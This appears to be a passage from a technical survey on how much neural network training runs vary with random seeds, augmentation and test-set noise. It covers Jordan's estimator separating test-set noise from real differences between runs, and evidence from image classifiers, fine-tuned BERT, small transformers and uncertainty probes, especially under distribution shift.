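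Without augmentation, x₂ is always zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value. Two runs that start with w₂ at 0.3 and −0.2 both learn w₁ = 1 and fit the training data perfectly. On a coloured background with x₂ = 1, they predict 1.3 and 0.8.

Augmentation now sets x₂ to +1 or −1 at random, and a run starts from w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.3. If the first draw is +1, the prediction is 0.3 and the shortfall is 0.7, so the weights become 0.07 and 0.37. If it is −1, the prediction is −0.3 and the shortfall is 1.3, so they become 0.13 and 0.17. After one step, the two possible runs already give different predictions for the coloured background, 0.44 and 0.30. But both values of x₂ keep occurring as training continues, and only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fit both, so every run ends at those weights, whatever its draws and starting weights.

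So in this small model, augmentation adds randomness to how the weights change during training but makes their final values more certain, though only for the inputs it varies. If a third input were always zero, even after augmentation, its weight would stay at its initial value. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, cites a similar result by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They found that runs can differ more on test inputs outside the range of the training data, because the predictions there depend more on the initial weights.

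Deep networks usually remain underspecified even with augmentation, so runs with different random draws can end at different weights. Small early differences do not fade. Summers and Dinneen (2021) demonstrated this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one initial weight by one bit, the smallest possible change. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

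The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy, but networks with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Over 100 runs that each changed a different weight by one bit, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images.

Linear models made exactly the same test predictions in every run, even with one-bit changes to their weights. Adding a single fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.28 points. Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source of randomness that alters the weights at all will produce at least as much spread as a one-bit change does. Augmentation alters the weights as soon as it changes one crop. Jordan repeated the experiment with his own CIFAR-10 pipeline and got much the same effect by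 changing only the first batch of training data.

### How the sources compare

Bouthillier and colleagues compared sources of variance on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. Besides resampling the data, they separately varied augmentation, initial weights, dropout and data order. They also did 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise.

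Changing the initial weights affected results about as much as changing the data order. Resampling had the largest effect, but each resample also changed the test examples. A simple model of the chance variation expected from a finite test set matched most of the variance from resampling, so much of that variance would probably disappear if all runs used the same shifted test set.

Summers and Dinneen give separate numbers for augmentation, which in their pipeline was random crops and flips. For each row of the table, they trained 100 networks and varied only the source of randomness named in that row. The arithmetic row refers to cuDNN, an Nvidia library that by default adds numbers in a varying order to save time.

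| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so the effects of the four sources are nearly indistinguishable. If the sources had contributed independently, their variances would have added up to a combined standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The actual value was 0.26, which is consistent with any one source being enough to cause nearly the whole spread. Adding augmentation to a pipeline that already shuffles its data may therefore add little to the spread.

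Summers and Dinneen also kept runs identical for the first part of training and let the seed vary only afterwards. When the runs shared the first 50 of the 500 passes through the data, the final spread was nearly as large as before, and it shrank gradually as the shared part got longer. A random augmentation in the middle of training can still change the final model.

Results were similar for a small language model and for a larger network on ImageNet. On ImageNet, two runs disagreed on 20.6% of images after a one-bit change and on 20.7% when all sources of randomness varied. The exception was MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, where two runs disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change and on 0.56% when all sources varied.

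How much each seed matters also depends on the length of training. Jordan wrote a CIFAR-10 pipeline with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and trained 4,000 networks per condition. With a single pass through the data, varying any one seed gave 25 to 40% less variance than varying all three. With 64 passes, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying all three seeds gave 0.160. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. Jordan cites one study in which fixing the initial weights made predictions more consistent but fixing the data order had no effect, and another that found data order more important.

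These comparisons all used test data from the same source as the training data. On shifted data, the sources may not be so interchangeable.

### Training without augmentation can increase the spread

Removing augmentation usually lowers accuracy, and less accurate pipelines may vary more for that reason alone. Jordan tried to separate the effect of augmentation from the effect of accuracy. His standard pipeline used random flips, shifts of up to two pixels and Cutout, which hides a square patch of the image. It averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. He then made two weaker versions, one with the same augmentation but with a fixed 80% of the training images removed, and one with all the images but no augmentation.

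Both versions averaged 87.5%, but the one without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs, so its standard deviation was almost twice as large. It also gained more from pooling the predictions of a large group of networks, which raised it to 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for the version trained on less data. This suggests that the networks trained without augmentation made more varied mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

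Jordan concludes that augmentation reduces variance but says the mechanism is unknown. In the two-weight model, augmentation narrowed the spread by constraining a weight that the original data had left undetermined, and something similar may happen in deep networks. Jordan's experiment does not test that explanation, and its two versions differ in the amount of data as well as in augmentation, which could itself affect the spread. The experiment covers one dataset with mild augmentation and no distribution shift, and Jordan calls the investigation preliminary.

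Mintun and colleagues' results on corrupted images give some evidence about shifted data. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with each method. The table shows percentage error rates, plus or minus the standard deviation across runs, for three of their new corruptions. Blue noise and brown noise are kinds of random grain, and chromatic aberration is the colour fringing that a poor lens produces.

| Augmentation in training | Blue noise | Brown noise | Chromatic aberration |
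|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 42.9 ± 5.1 | 27.2 ± 0.5 | 42.9 ± 2.7 |
| AutoAugment | 17.7 ± 1.7 | 17.5 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 1.8 |
| AugMix | 9.8 ± 0.7 | 27.8 ± 1.3 | 19.2 ± 1.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 9.0 ± 1.1 | 30.1 ± 1.1 | 59.5 ± 3.5 |

On blue noise, all three methods reduced both the error and its spread across seeds. On brown noise, AugMix left the error almost unchanged and more than doubled the spread. Patch Gaussian increased both on chromatic aberration. Lower error does not always come with a narrower spread. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian reduced the error on blue noise from 68.6% to 60.3%, but the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2.9 points.

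These standard deviations are rough because each method had only five or ten runs. The default training also included simple augmentation, so the table does not compare augmentation with none. Still, it makes it hard to defend any general rule about whether augmentation widens or narrows the spread under shift. Averages can also hide the differences. Across all the standard CIFAR-10 corruptions, AugMix had a standard deviation of 0.2 points and default training had 0.6, but these figures do not indicate the result on brown noise. Researchers have to measure the spread separately for each pipeline and each shifted test set.

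### Random draws in the test data

Testing can also add randomness. If a program adds random grain to the test photographs each time it evaluates a model, two evaluations of the same model can give different scores.

Suppose the grain is independent across a test set of 10,000 images, and for 1,000 of them the model has a 50% chance of being right, depending on the grain. The number of correct answers among those 1,000 then has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16 images. That is 0.16 percentage points of accuracy, not much less than the spread between runs in Summers and Dinneen's table. With 1,000 test images, 100 of which depend on the grain in this way, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points.

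Researchers can avoid this by drawing the corruptions once and giving every model the same images. Freezing the draws helps here because the aim is to compare models on equal terms. The result then applies to those particular draws. Scoring one model on several newly corrupted copies of the test set will show how much the choice of draws matters.

Mintun and colleagues applied their corruptions in memory, and they warn that loading corrupted images from compressed files instead can affect results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. If some scores come from compressed files and others from images corrupted in memory, the spread of those scores would also include this difference.

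Some pipelines also augment the test images and report the accuracy of the model's average prediction over several versions of each image. Summers and Dinneen found that this makes runs more alike. Averaging over flips and 81 crops lowered the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.26 to 0.19 points without extra training. Each prediction takes more computation, though, and the score applies only to a model used with this averaging. Someone who plans to use the model on single, unaltered images should test it on those.

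### What a fixed seed does

A run can give the same result each time if every seed, the software and the hardware stay the same. Developers need this repeatability to find bugs, and the experiments that isolated single sources of variation depended on it. Bouthillier and colleagues checked their pipelines by training five times with each of five seeds for every source of variation, and found many bugs. They could not make the image-segmentation pipeline fully repeatable. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, making cuDNN do its arithmetic in a fixed order made the library about 15% slower.

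A repeatable score can still be unusual for its pipeline. Jordan's standard pipeline averaged 94.42% over 60,000 runs, but some seeds gave more than 95%. If a paper reported one of those runs with its seed, anyone could reproduce the score exactly, but it would mislead readers about what the pipeline normally achieves.

Fixing only some of the seeds causes a milder version of the same problem. When Jordan trained networks for four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.45 points with all seeds varying and 0.38 with only the initial weights varying. The missing variance, 0.45² − 0.38², corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 points. All the runs share this error, so averaging more of them does not remove it. After 64 passes the missing part was too small to detect, but that was measured on unshifted test images. Since varying all the seeds takes no more compute than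 varying one, there is little reason to rely on that result.

Using the same seed for two different pipelines does not make the comparison fair. Many programs take all their random numbers from one generator. If only one pipeline uses AugMix, AugMix uses up numbers that would otherwise have determined the next shuffle of the data, and the two runs then process their examples in different orders. Separate generators for weights, order and augmentation, like those in Jordan's pipeline, prevent this, so both pipelines can start from the same weights and process the same images in the same order. Even so, the instability that Summers and Dinneen found will make the two runs diverge within a few passes through the data, so matching the seeds may cancel very little of the chance difference between them.

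## Separating test-set noise from real differences between runs

Two runs of the same pipeline can produce equally good models that score differently, because the test set is finite and one model may happen to get more of its examples right. The models may also truly differ, in which case one would stay ahead however much more data from the same source they were tested on. The standard deviation across runs mixes these two effects. Jordan developed a way to separate them and found that in ordinary image training, nearly all of the spread on unshifted data was test-set noise, while on shifted data a much larger share came from real differences between models.

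### Splitting the variance

Let h be one trained model and S a test set of n examples. Then err_S(h) is the share of those n examples that h gets wrong, and err(h) is the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution that supplied the test set. For a single example (x, y), err_xy(h) is 1 if h gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Var_h means the variance over runs, E_S the average over possible test sets, and E_xy the average over examples. Jordan proves that

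E_S[ Var_h( err_S(h) ) ] = (1 − 1/n) · Var_h( err(h) ) + (1/n) · E_xy[ Var_h( err_xy(h) ) ]

The left side is the variance that researchers see in their scores, averaged over test sets. Var_h( err(h) ) is the *distribution-wise variance*, the variance between runs in true accuracy. The last term is test-set noise. It halves when the test set doubles in size, whereas the distribution-wise term hardly changes. (Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so both have the same variance.)

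Rearranging the equation gives Jordan's estimator of the distribution-wise variance:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · [ Var_h( err_S(h) ) − (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

Here εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong, and the sum covers all n examples. The subtracted term is the variance that scores would have if a run's errors on different examples were independent. If runs that fail on one example tend to fail on others too, the observed variance will exceed this amount, and the excess estimates the real differences between runs. The estimator is unbiased: it gives the right value on average over possible test sets.

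Suppose a test set has 100 images, all runs agree on 80 of them, and each run has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. If the errors are independent, the number of correct answers has a variance of 20 × 0.25 = 5, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs. If the observed standard deviation is 3 points, the excess variance is 9 − 5 = 4, so the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If it is 2.2 points, there is no sign of real differences, although two runs will sometimes score five points apart.

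To use the estimator, researchers need to record which examples each run got right as well as its overall accuracy. They also need a fair number of runs, because the estimate is often a small difference between two larger quantities and can come out negative when there are few runs. The formula assumes that the test examples are independent draws. If all the photographs come from a handful of wildlife cameras, a model that does badly at one camera will get many images wrong together. The estimate includes this as a real difference between runs, but the difference may not carry over to other cameras.

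### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

Jordan applied the estimator to his 60,000 runs of a standard CIFAR-10 pipeline, each with 64 passes through the data. On the 10,000 test images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Independent errors would have given 0.145. Squaring both and subtracting gives

0.149² − 0.145² = 0.0222 − 0.0210 = 0.0012

The square root is about 0.03 points. (Jordan reports 0.033, and n/(n − 1) is too close to 1 here to visibly change the result.) Real differences between the models therefore account for only about a twentieth of the variance in their scores.

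The results on individual images are consistent with this. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% correctly labelled one difficult test image and 60.7% correctly labelled another. If the errors were independent, 21.97% (0.362 × 0.607) should have labelled both correctly, and 21.83% did. Only five of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images differed from their expected figure by more than 2 percentage points.

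Jordan also split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do best on the first half should also do well on the second. But the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half did no better than average on the second. Someone who keeps retraining until a network passes 95% has therefore mostly found one that happens to do well on those 10,000 images.

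This holds only for well-trained networks. After four passes through the training data, networks that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. Independent errors alone would give 0.22, so the real differences had a standard deviation of 0.52, because variances add. Poor settings can also create real differences that barely show in the raw spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance rose about fivefold.

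Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, had earlier scanned seeds on a similar scale and concluded that some are intrinsically better than others. His table gives accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet networks were pretrained, and each run trained a new output layer and then fine-tuned the whole network.

| Training | Seeds | Mean ± standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
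| CIFAR-10, 30 seconds | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 minute | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

The gap between the best and worst runs depends heavily on how many seeds someone tries. Picard points out that computer-vision researchers would treat a gap of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, or half a point on ImageNet, as a significant advance, but gaps of about this size are expected with 10,000 seeds and 50 seeds respectively. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution typically span about 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.8 points at a standard deviation of 0.23. Fifty draws span about 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.45 points at a standard deviation of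 0.1. These gaps are therefore no evidence that any seed was exceptional.

Picard based his conclusion on the spread staying constant after accuracy stopped rising. Test-set noise would also produce a constant spread. Scoring his networks on a second set of images could have settled the question, but he did not do this. His networks were less accurate than Jordan's, so some of the spread may have come from real differences between runs, as it did in Jordan's short trainings.

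Both results suggest that a gain from trying many seeds may be mostly test-set noise, in which case it will disappear on new images. Picard suspects that many published results are overstated because researchers who repeatedly adjust a model are also trying new seeds without meaning to.

Jordan can also predict how large the noise should be. He relies on a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that repeated runs are, taken together, well calibrated. Of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", for example, about 30% really are cats. Consider a task with two classes and an image that a share q of runs labels positive. If the runs are calibrated, such images are positive with probability q, so a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance between runs on such an image is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaging over images and ignoring real differences gives

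Var_h( err_S(h) ) ≈ error rate / (2n)

With a 10% error rate, the standard deviation of test accuracy across runs should be about 0.22 points on 10,000 test images and 0.71 points on 1,000. Across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10, the formula behind these estimates explained 99.6% of the variation in the results.

The more familiar binomial formula, which divides error rate × (1 − error rate) by n, overestimated the variance between runs on ordinary CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 2.5. It assumes that every image is equally likely to be misclassified, whereas the runs agree on most images. The binomial formula is better for estimating how far a single score may lie from the model's true accuracy, because it includes the error from sampling the test images. Training more runs does not remove this error, since all runs are tested on the same images.

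### Other measures and physical tests

Jordan's result concerns accuracy, and seeds can matter much more for other measures. One is *certified robustness*, the share of inputs for which an algorithm can prove that no small change would alter the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared seeds across test sets in a similar way and found correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%, compared with the 3.1% it attributes to Jordan. Seeds that did well on one set tended to do well on another, so at least part of the difference between seeds was real. Because the two correlations differed so much, the paper draws no firm conclusion about whether certified robustness carries over from one test set to another.

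Real differences between runs were also larger than sampling noise in image generation. *The FID Lottery* trained a model 25 times with the same recipe and generated ten fresh sets of images from each trained model. It scored each set with FID, which compares generated images with real ones. The standard deviation was 0.438 between trainings and 0.137 between sets of images from the same model, so drawing more images could not have removed most of the spread.

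The same trained model can score differently each time it is tested on a physical robot. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) repeated its tests of robot controllers and found that the number of successes out of ten changed by 2.0 on average. For the controller ACT, the differences between four training seeds were no larger than expected by chance. The scores of another controller, Diffusion Policy, varied more than independent trials would, both between seeds and when the same model was tested again. Without the repeated tests, researchers could easily have mistaken measurement noise in ACT's scores for an effect of the seed.

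### Real differences on shifted images

To examine distribution shift, Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet. Their accuracy on the validation images averaged 71.0%. He then applied his estimator to five test sets.

| Test set | What it contains | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Images from the original source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New images from a repeat of the original collection | 0.071 |
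| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Line drawings | 0.257 |

On the validation set, the raw standard deviation was 0.118 points, so most of the spread was noise, as on CIFAR-10. ImageNet-V2 had a wider raw spread, mainly because it has only a fifth as many images. On the other three sets, scores varied clearly more than independent errors would explain. Their distribution-wise variances were at least 6 times that of ImageNet-V2, and ImageNet-Sketch's was 13 times as large. Jordan calculates that, if accuracy is roughly normally distributed, a group of 50 runs will on average contain two whose true accuracy on the ImageNet-Sketch distribution differs by more than 1 point.

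The validation figure is the least certain because, with 1,000 runs, the observed variance has a standard error of about 4.5%, roughly half of the excess that the estimate depends on. The true value could easily be 0.02 or 0.04, but either would be far below 0.179.

Differences between runs on shifted data are still small compared with the effects of some training methods. A standard deviation of about 0.2 points on ImageNet-R would be too small to explain the 10.7-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues obtained there with augmentation, but it could easily reverse the order of two methods half a point apart. In other fields, shifted data can increase the variation between runs much more. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the word error rates of six speech-recognition seeds spanned 0.04 points on familiar data and 8.57 points on a shifted set.

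Jordan also checked whether networks that were more accurate on one test set were more accurate on another. The correlation was strongest between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with an R² of 0.14. For every other pair, R² was below 0.01. Jordan suggests that this is because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both contain many sketch-like images. ImageNet-R also includes some drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so chance errors on the shared images may have contributed.

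Test-set noise limits how strong these relationships can look. Only about 8% of the variance in validation accuracy comes from real differences between runs (0.034² divided by 0.118²). Even if true accuracy on ImageNet perfectly determined true accuracy on sketches, validation scores could explain no more than about 8% of the variance in sketch scores. Choosing the best of many runs by validation accuracy would therefore be a poor way to find a network that handles sketches well.

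### Fifty runs on corrupted images

D'Amour and colleagues reported larger differences three years earlier. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 BiT models, larger networks that Google had pretrained on about 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights but differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the new weights were initialised, so their spread is not purely an effect of the seed.

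D'Amour and colleagues tested both groups on ImageNet-C at its highest severity and on ObjectNet. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent, plus or minus the standard deviation across runs.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
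| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

These raw standard deviations include test-set noise, but that noise cannot explain the result on pixelated images. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or 0.18 points, and the observed value was 13 times as large. If the scores were roughly normal, the best and worst of 50 such runs would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, although their accuracies on unaltered images would be within about half a point of each other.

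Accuracy still varied between runs of the pretrained BiT models. They were more accurate than the ResNet-50s on every test set, and their accuracy varied less on pixelated images but more when the contrast changed. The BiT models shared their pretrained weights, so the experiment does not measure any variation that repeating the pretraining would have added.

Accuracy on unaltered images correlated only weakly with accuracy under each corruption, as did accuracies under different corruptions with one another. Every 95% confidence interval for these correlations included zero. With 50 runs, the interval extends about 0.28 either side of a correlation near zero, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Test-set noise may also have hidden some of the relationship with accuracy on unaltered images. It is a less convincing explanation for the weak correlations between pixelation, contrast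 and blur, because most of the spread in those accuracies came from real differences between runs.

The ObjectNet spread was small enough that it might have been due to chance, so D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the correct and incorrect answers to each image among the runs. This keeps each image as hard as before but removes any consistent difference between runs. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much spread chance alone would produce. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much spread as the real runs.

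For ObjectNet, the p-value was 0.002 for the ResNet-50s and 0.000, to three decimal places, for the BiT models. For ImageNet, the values were 0.203 and 0.474, so chance could plausibly account for the differences there. D'Amour and colleagues treat the p-values as descriptive. Like Jordan's estimator, the test compares the observed spread with what independent errors would give, and it leads to the same conclusion about these two datasets.

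### Underspecification as an explanation

D'Amour and colleagues attribute the differences between runs under distribution shift to underspecification, meaning that the training data don't fully determine what a network learns and random choices during training determine the rest. For instance, one network might rely more on fine texture and another more on outline. Both cues work on clear photographs, so the networks would score the same there, but pixelation destroys fine texture and would hurt the first network more.

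They show mathematically how this can happen in a *random-feature model*, a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ · x)

D'Amour and colleagues study a network in which the seed sets the first-layer weights wⱼ and training fits only the output weights aⱼ. The non-linear function σ is fixed. When the network is large, almost every draw of the wⱼ gives nearly the same error on in-distribution data. They then take one draw and find the shift in the average input that most damages the resulting model. The same shift does less damage to a model built on a different draw. In-distribution tests cannot show which of the two models is vulnerable to that shift.

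The analysis proves that equally accurate models can have different weaknesses. But D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift to harm one particular model, so the analysis does not show that ordinary shifts such as blur will expose these weaknesses. The 50 ResNet-50 runs are the evidence that an ordinary corruption can expose them.

Models did not consistently vary more where they were less accurate. The ResNet-50s were less accurate on blurred images than on pixelated ones, yet the spread in their accuracy was less than a third as large. On ObjectNet, they were about as accurate as on pixelated images, with only a twelfth of the spread. The spread therefore depends on something about the shift besides its difficulty. Underspecification is consistent with this but doesn't predict which shifts will produce the largest spread.

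Jordan leaves the cause of the extra variance open. In an appendix, he connects his results to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theory that initial weights matter more for test inputs outside the training range. The larger variance on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-V2 fits that theory, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism because Jordan did not vary the initial weights separately in this experiment.

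Neither study isolates random augmentation as the cause. Jordan's ImageNet pipeline used random crops and flips, but the initial weights and data order also changed from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues did not vary augmentation separately either. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to train runs that differ only in their augmentation seed and score them on shifted test sets. Jordan's separate experiment, in which augmentation reduced the spread between runs, used only unshifted images.

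## How much runs differ in language models, probes and other systems

Language models that perform equally well on in-distribution data can also differ widely on out-of-distribution data, sometimes by much more than image classifiers do. The spread depends heavily on the task and the pipeline, and some systems hardly vary.

### BERT and the swapped sentences

An early demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google had *pretrained*, meaning first trained on a large amount of general text. Researchers adapt such a model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, a shorter round of training on labelled examples. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights. According to *Understanding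 the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and in the random batching of the training examples.

On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, which tests whether a model uses sentence structure. In some of its pairs, the subject and object swap places: "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0 to 66.2% across runs. A model that predicts "yes" whenever two sentences share the same words would get all of them wrong. Random guessing would get about half right, so even the best run was only moderately better than guessing.

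Test-set noise cannot produce a range that wide. On 1,000 pairs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, so 100 equally good runs would typically span about 8 points.

The runs also seem to have learned different strategies. On the part of HANS where the two sentences share their words, some runs used syntax with reasonable success, and the rest failed badly because they largely ignored word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* cites later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss. Gradually changing one network's weights into another's keeps the loss low if both networks are in the same group, but raises it along the way if they are not. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many such end points, that a network with few built-in biases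 is equally likely to reach any of them, and that more consistent results may require models with stronger biases.

Fine-tuning can be unstable on familiar data too. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 points for the larger, or 0.21 and 2.08 points after he removed test-set noise. Real differences between runs therefore made up about 7% of the variance for the smaller model and 86% for the larger. Choosing a good seed helped the smaller model little, since the 15% of runs that did best on the validation data beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 points.

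### Small networks that learn different rules

McCoy and colleagues' runs changed the initial weights and the data order together. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* separated the two by training 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch. The networks classified strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could learn either rule and classify every training string correctly.

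The shifted test set contained 1,000 strings on which the counting and nesting rules disagree, such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. The experimenters scored the networks by the nesting rule, so a network that only counted would score 0%. Nothing in the training data favoured nesting, so this choice was arbitrary, and the score measures which rule a network learned.

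The experiment covered 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay (a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training). Each combination had five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order, which gave 15 runs per combination and 270 networks in total. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. To compare the two sources of variation fairly, the experimenters took three seeds of each kind and measured the range of accuracy on the shifted strings when only one kind of seed changed. The range was at least 10 points in a plurality of cases and above 90 points in the most extreme. Data order and initial weights had similar effects.

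The spread also depended on weight decay and the number of layers. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified the shifted strings by their first symbol alone, which gave about 55% accuracy, and the others mostly counted. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned the counting rule. Those runs gave almost identical answers and were wrong on nearly every shifted string, so a narrow spread is not evidence that a pipeline is robust. Three-layer networks varied most, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%.

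For comparison, the experimenters trained LSTMs, older networks that read a string one symbol at a time. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the shifted strings. This fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that stronger built-in preferences make runs more consistent, but the LSTMs also had more weights than the transformers (about 250,000 versus 53,000 to 153,000).

When runs split into groups like this, the mean and standard deviation can be misleading. If half the runs score 0% and half score 90%, the mean is 45%, even though no run scores close to that. Listing the individual scores would show the split.

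The networks' internal workings gave some indication of which rule they had learned. In some networks, an attention head, a component that weighs the symbols the network has read, consistently picked out either the places where nesting broke down or the places where it held. The experimenters could see this pattern using only familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the shifted strings, but only 68% of the networks that scored that well had one. The method also required knowing both candidate rules in advance, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task.

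The experiment used tiny networks, and the paper notes that random variation matters less at larger scale but does not disappear. Jordan's result for the two sizes of BERT is a counterexample to that trend, at least for fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### Probes that estimate uncertainty

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Training one takes far less compute than training the language model, so researchers can easily repeat it. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. They call their evaluation framework ProbeDrift.

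They measured the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio. One discards the model's answers in order of estimated uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve, AUC, gives the ratio:

PRR = ( AUC_probe − AUC_random ) / ( AUC_oracle − AUC_random )

The oracle discards the worst answers first. A probe that does as well as the oracle scores 1, one that matches chance scores 0, and one that does worse than chance scores below 0.

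Most of the ProbeDrift results come from a single seed. As a check, Stacey and colleagues retrained two probes with five seeds each on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The probes read either a middle layer or the top layer. The table gives the mean score, plus or minus the standard deviation across seeds. The middle column of results is for probes trained on a mixture of other datasets, and the last column is for probes trained only on datasets from a different task, such as summarising articles instead of answering questions.

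| Probe and test data | In distribution | Other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, SciQ (science questions) | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Top layer, SciQ | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |
| Middle layer, average of three datasets | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

In every row, the mean falls and the spread grows as the training data become less like the test data. On SciQ, the spread more than triples for the middle-layer probe and grows sixfold for the top-layer probe. A single seed can therefore be misleading in the hardest setting. The top-layer probe scored −0.33 there with the seed in the original results, which suggests that the probe is badly wrong, but its five-seed average was −0.02, which indicates that it is no longer informative.

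Averaging over three datasets halved the standard deviation of the middle-layer probe from 0.10 to 0.05. If seed effects were independent across datasets and equally large on each, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.10/√3, or about 0.06, which is close to the observed value. Stacey and colleagues take the 0.05 figure as support for their single-seed results.

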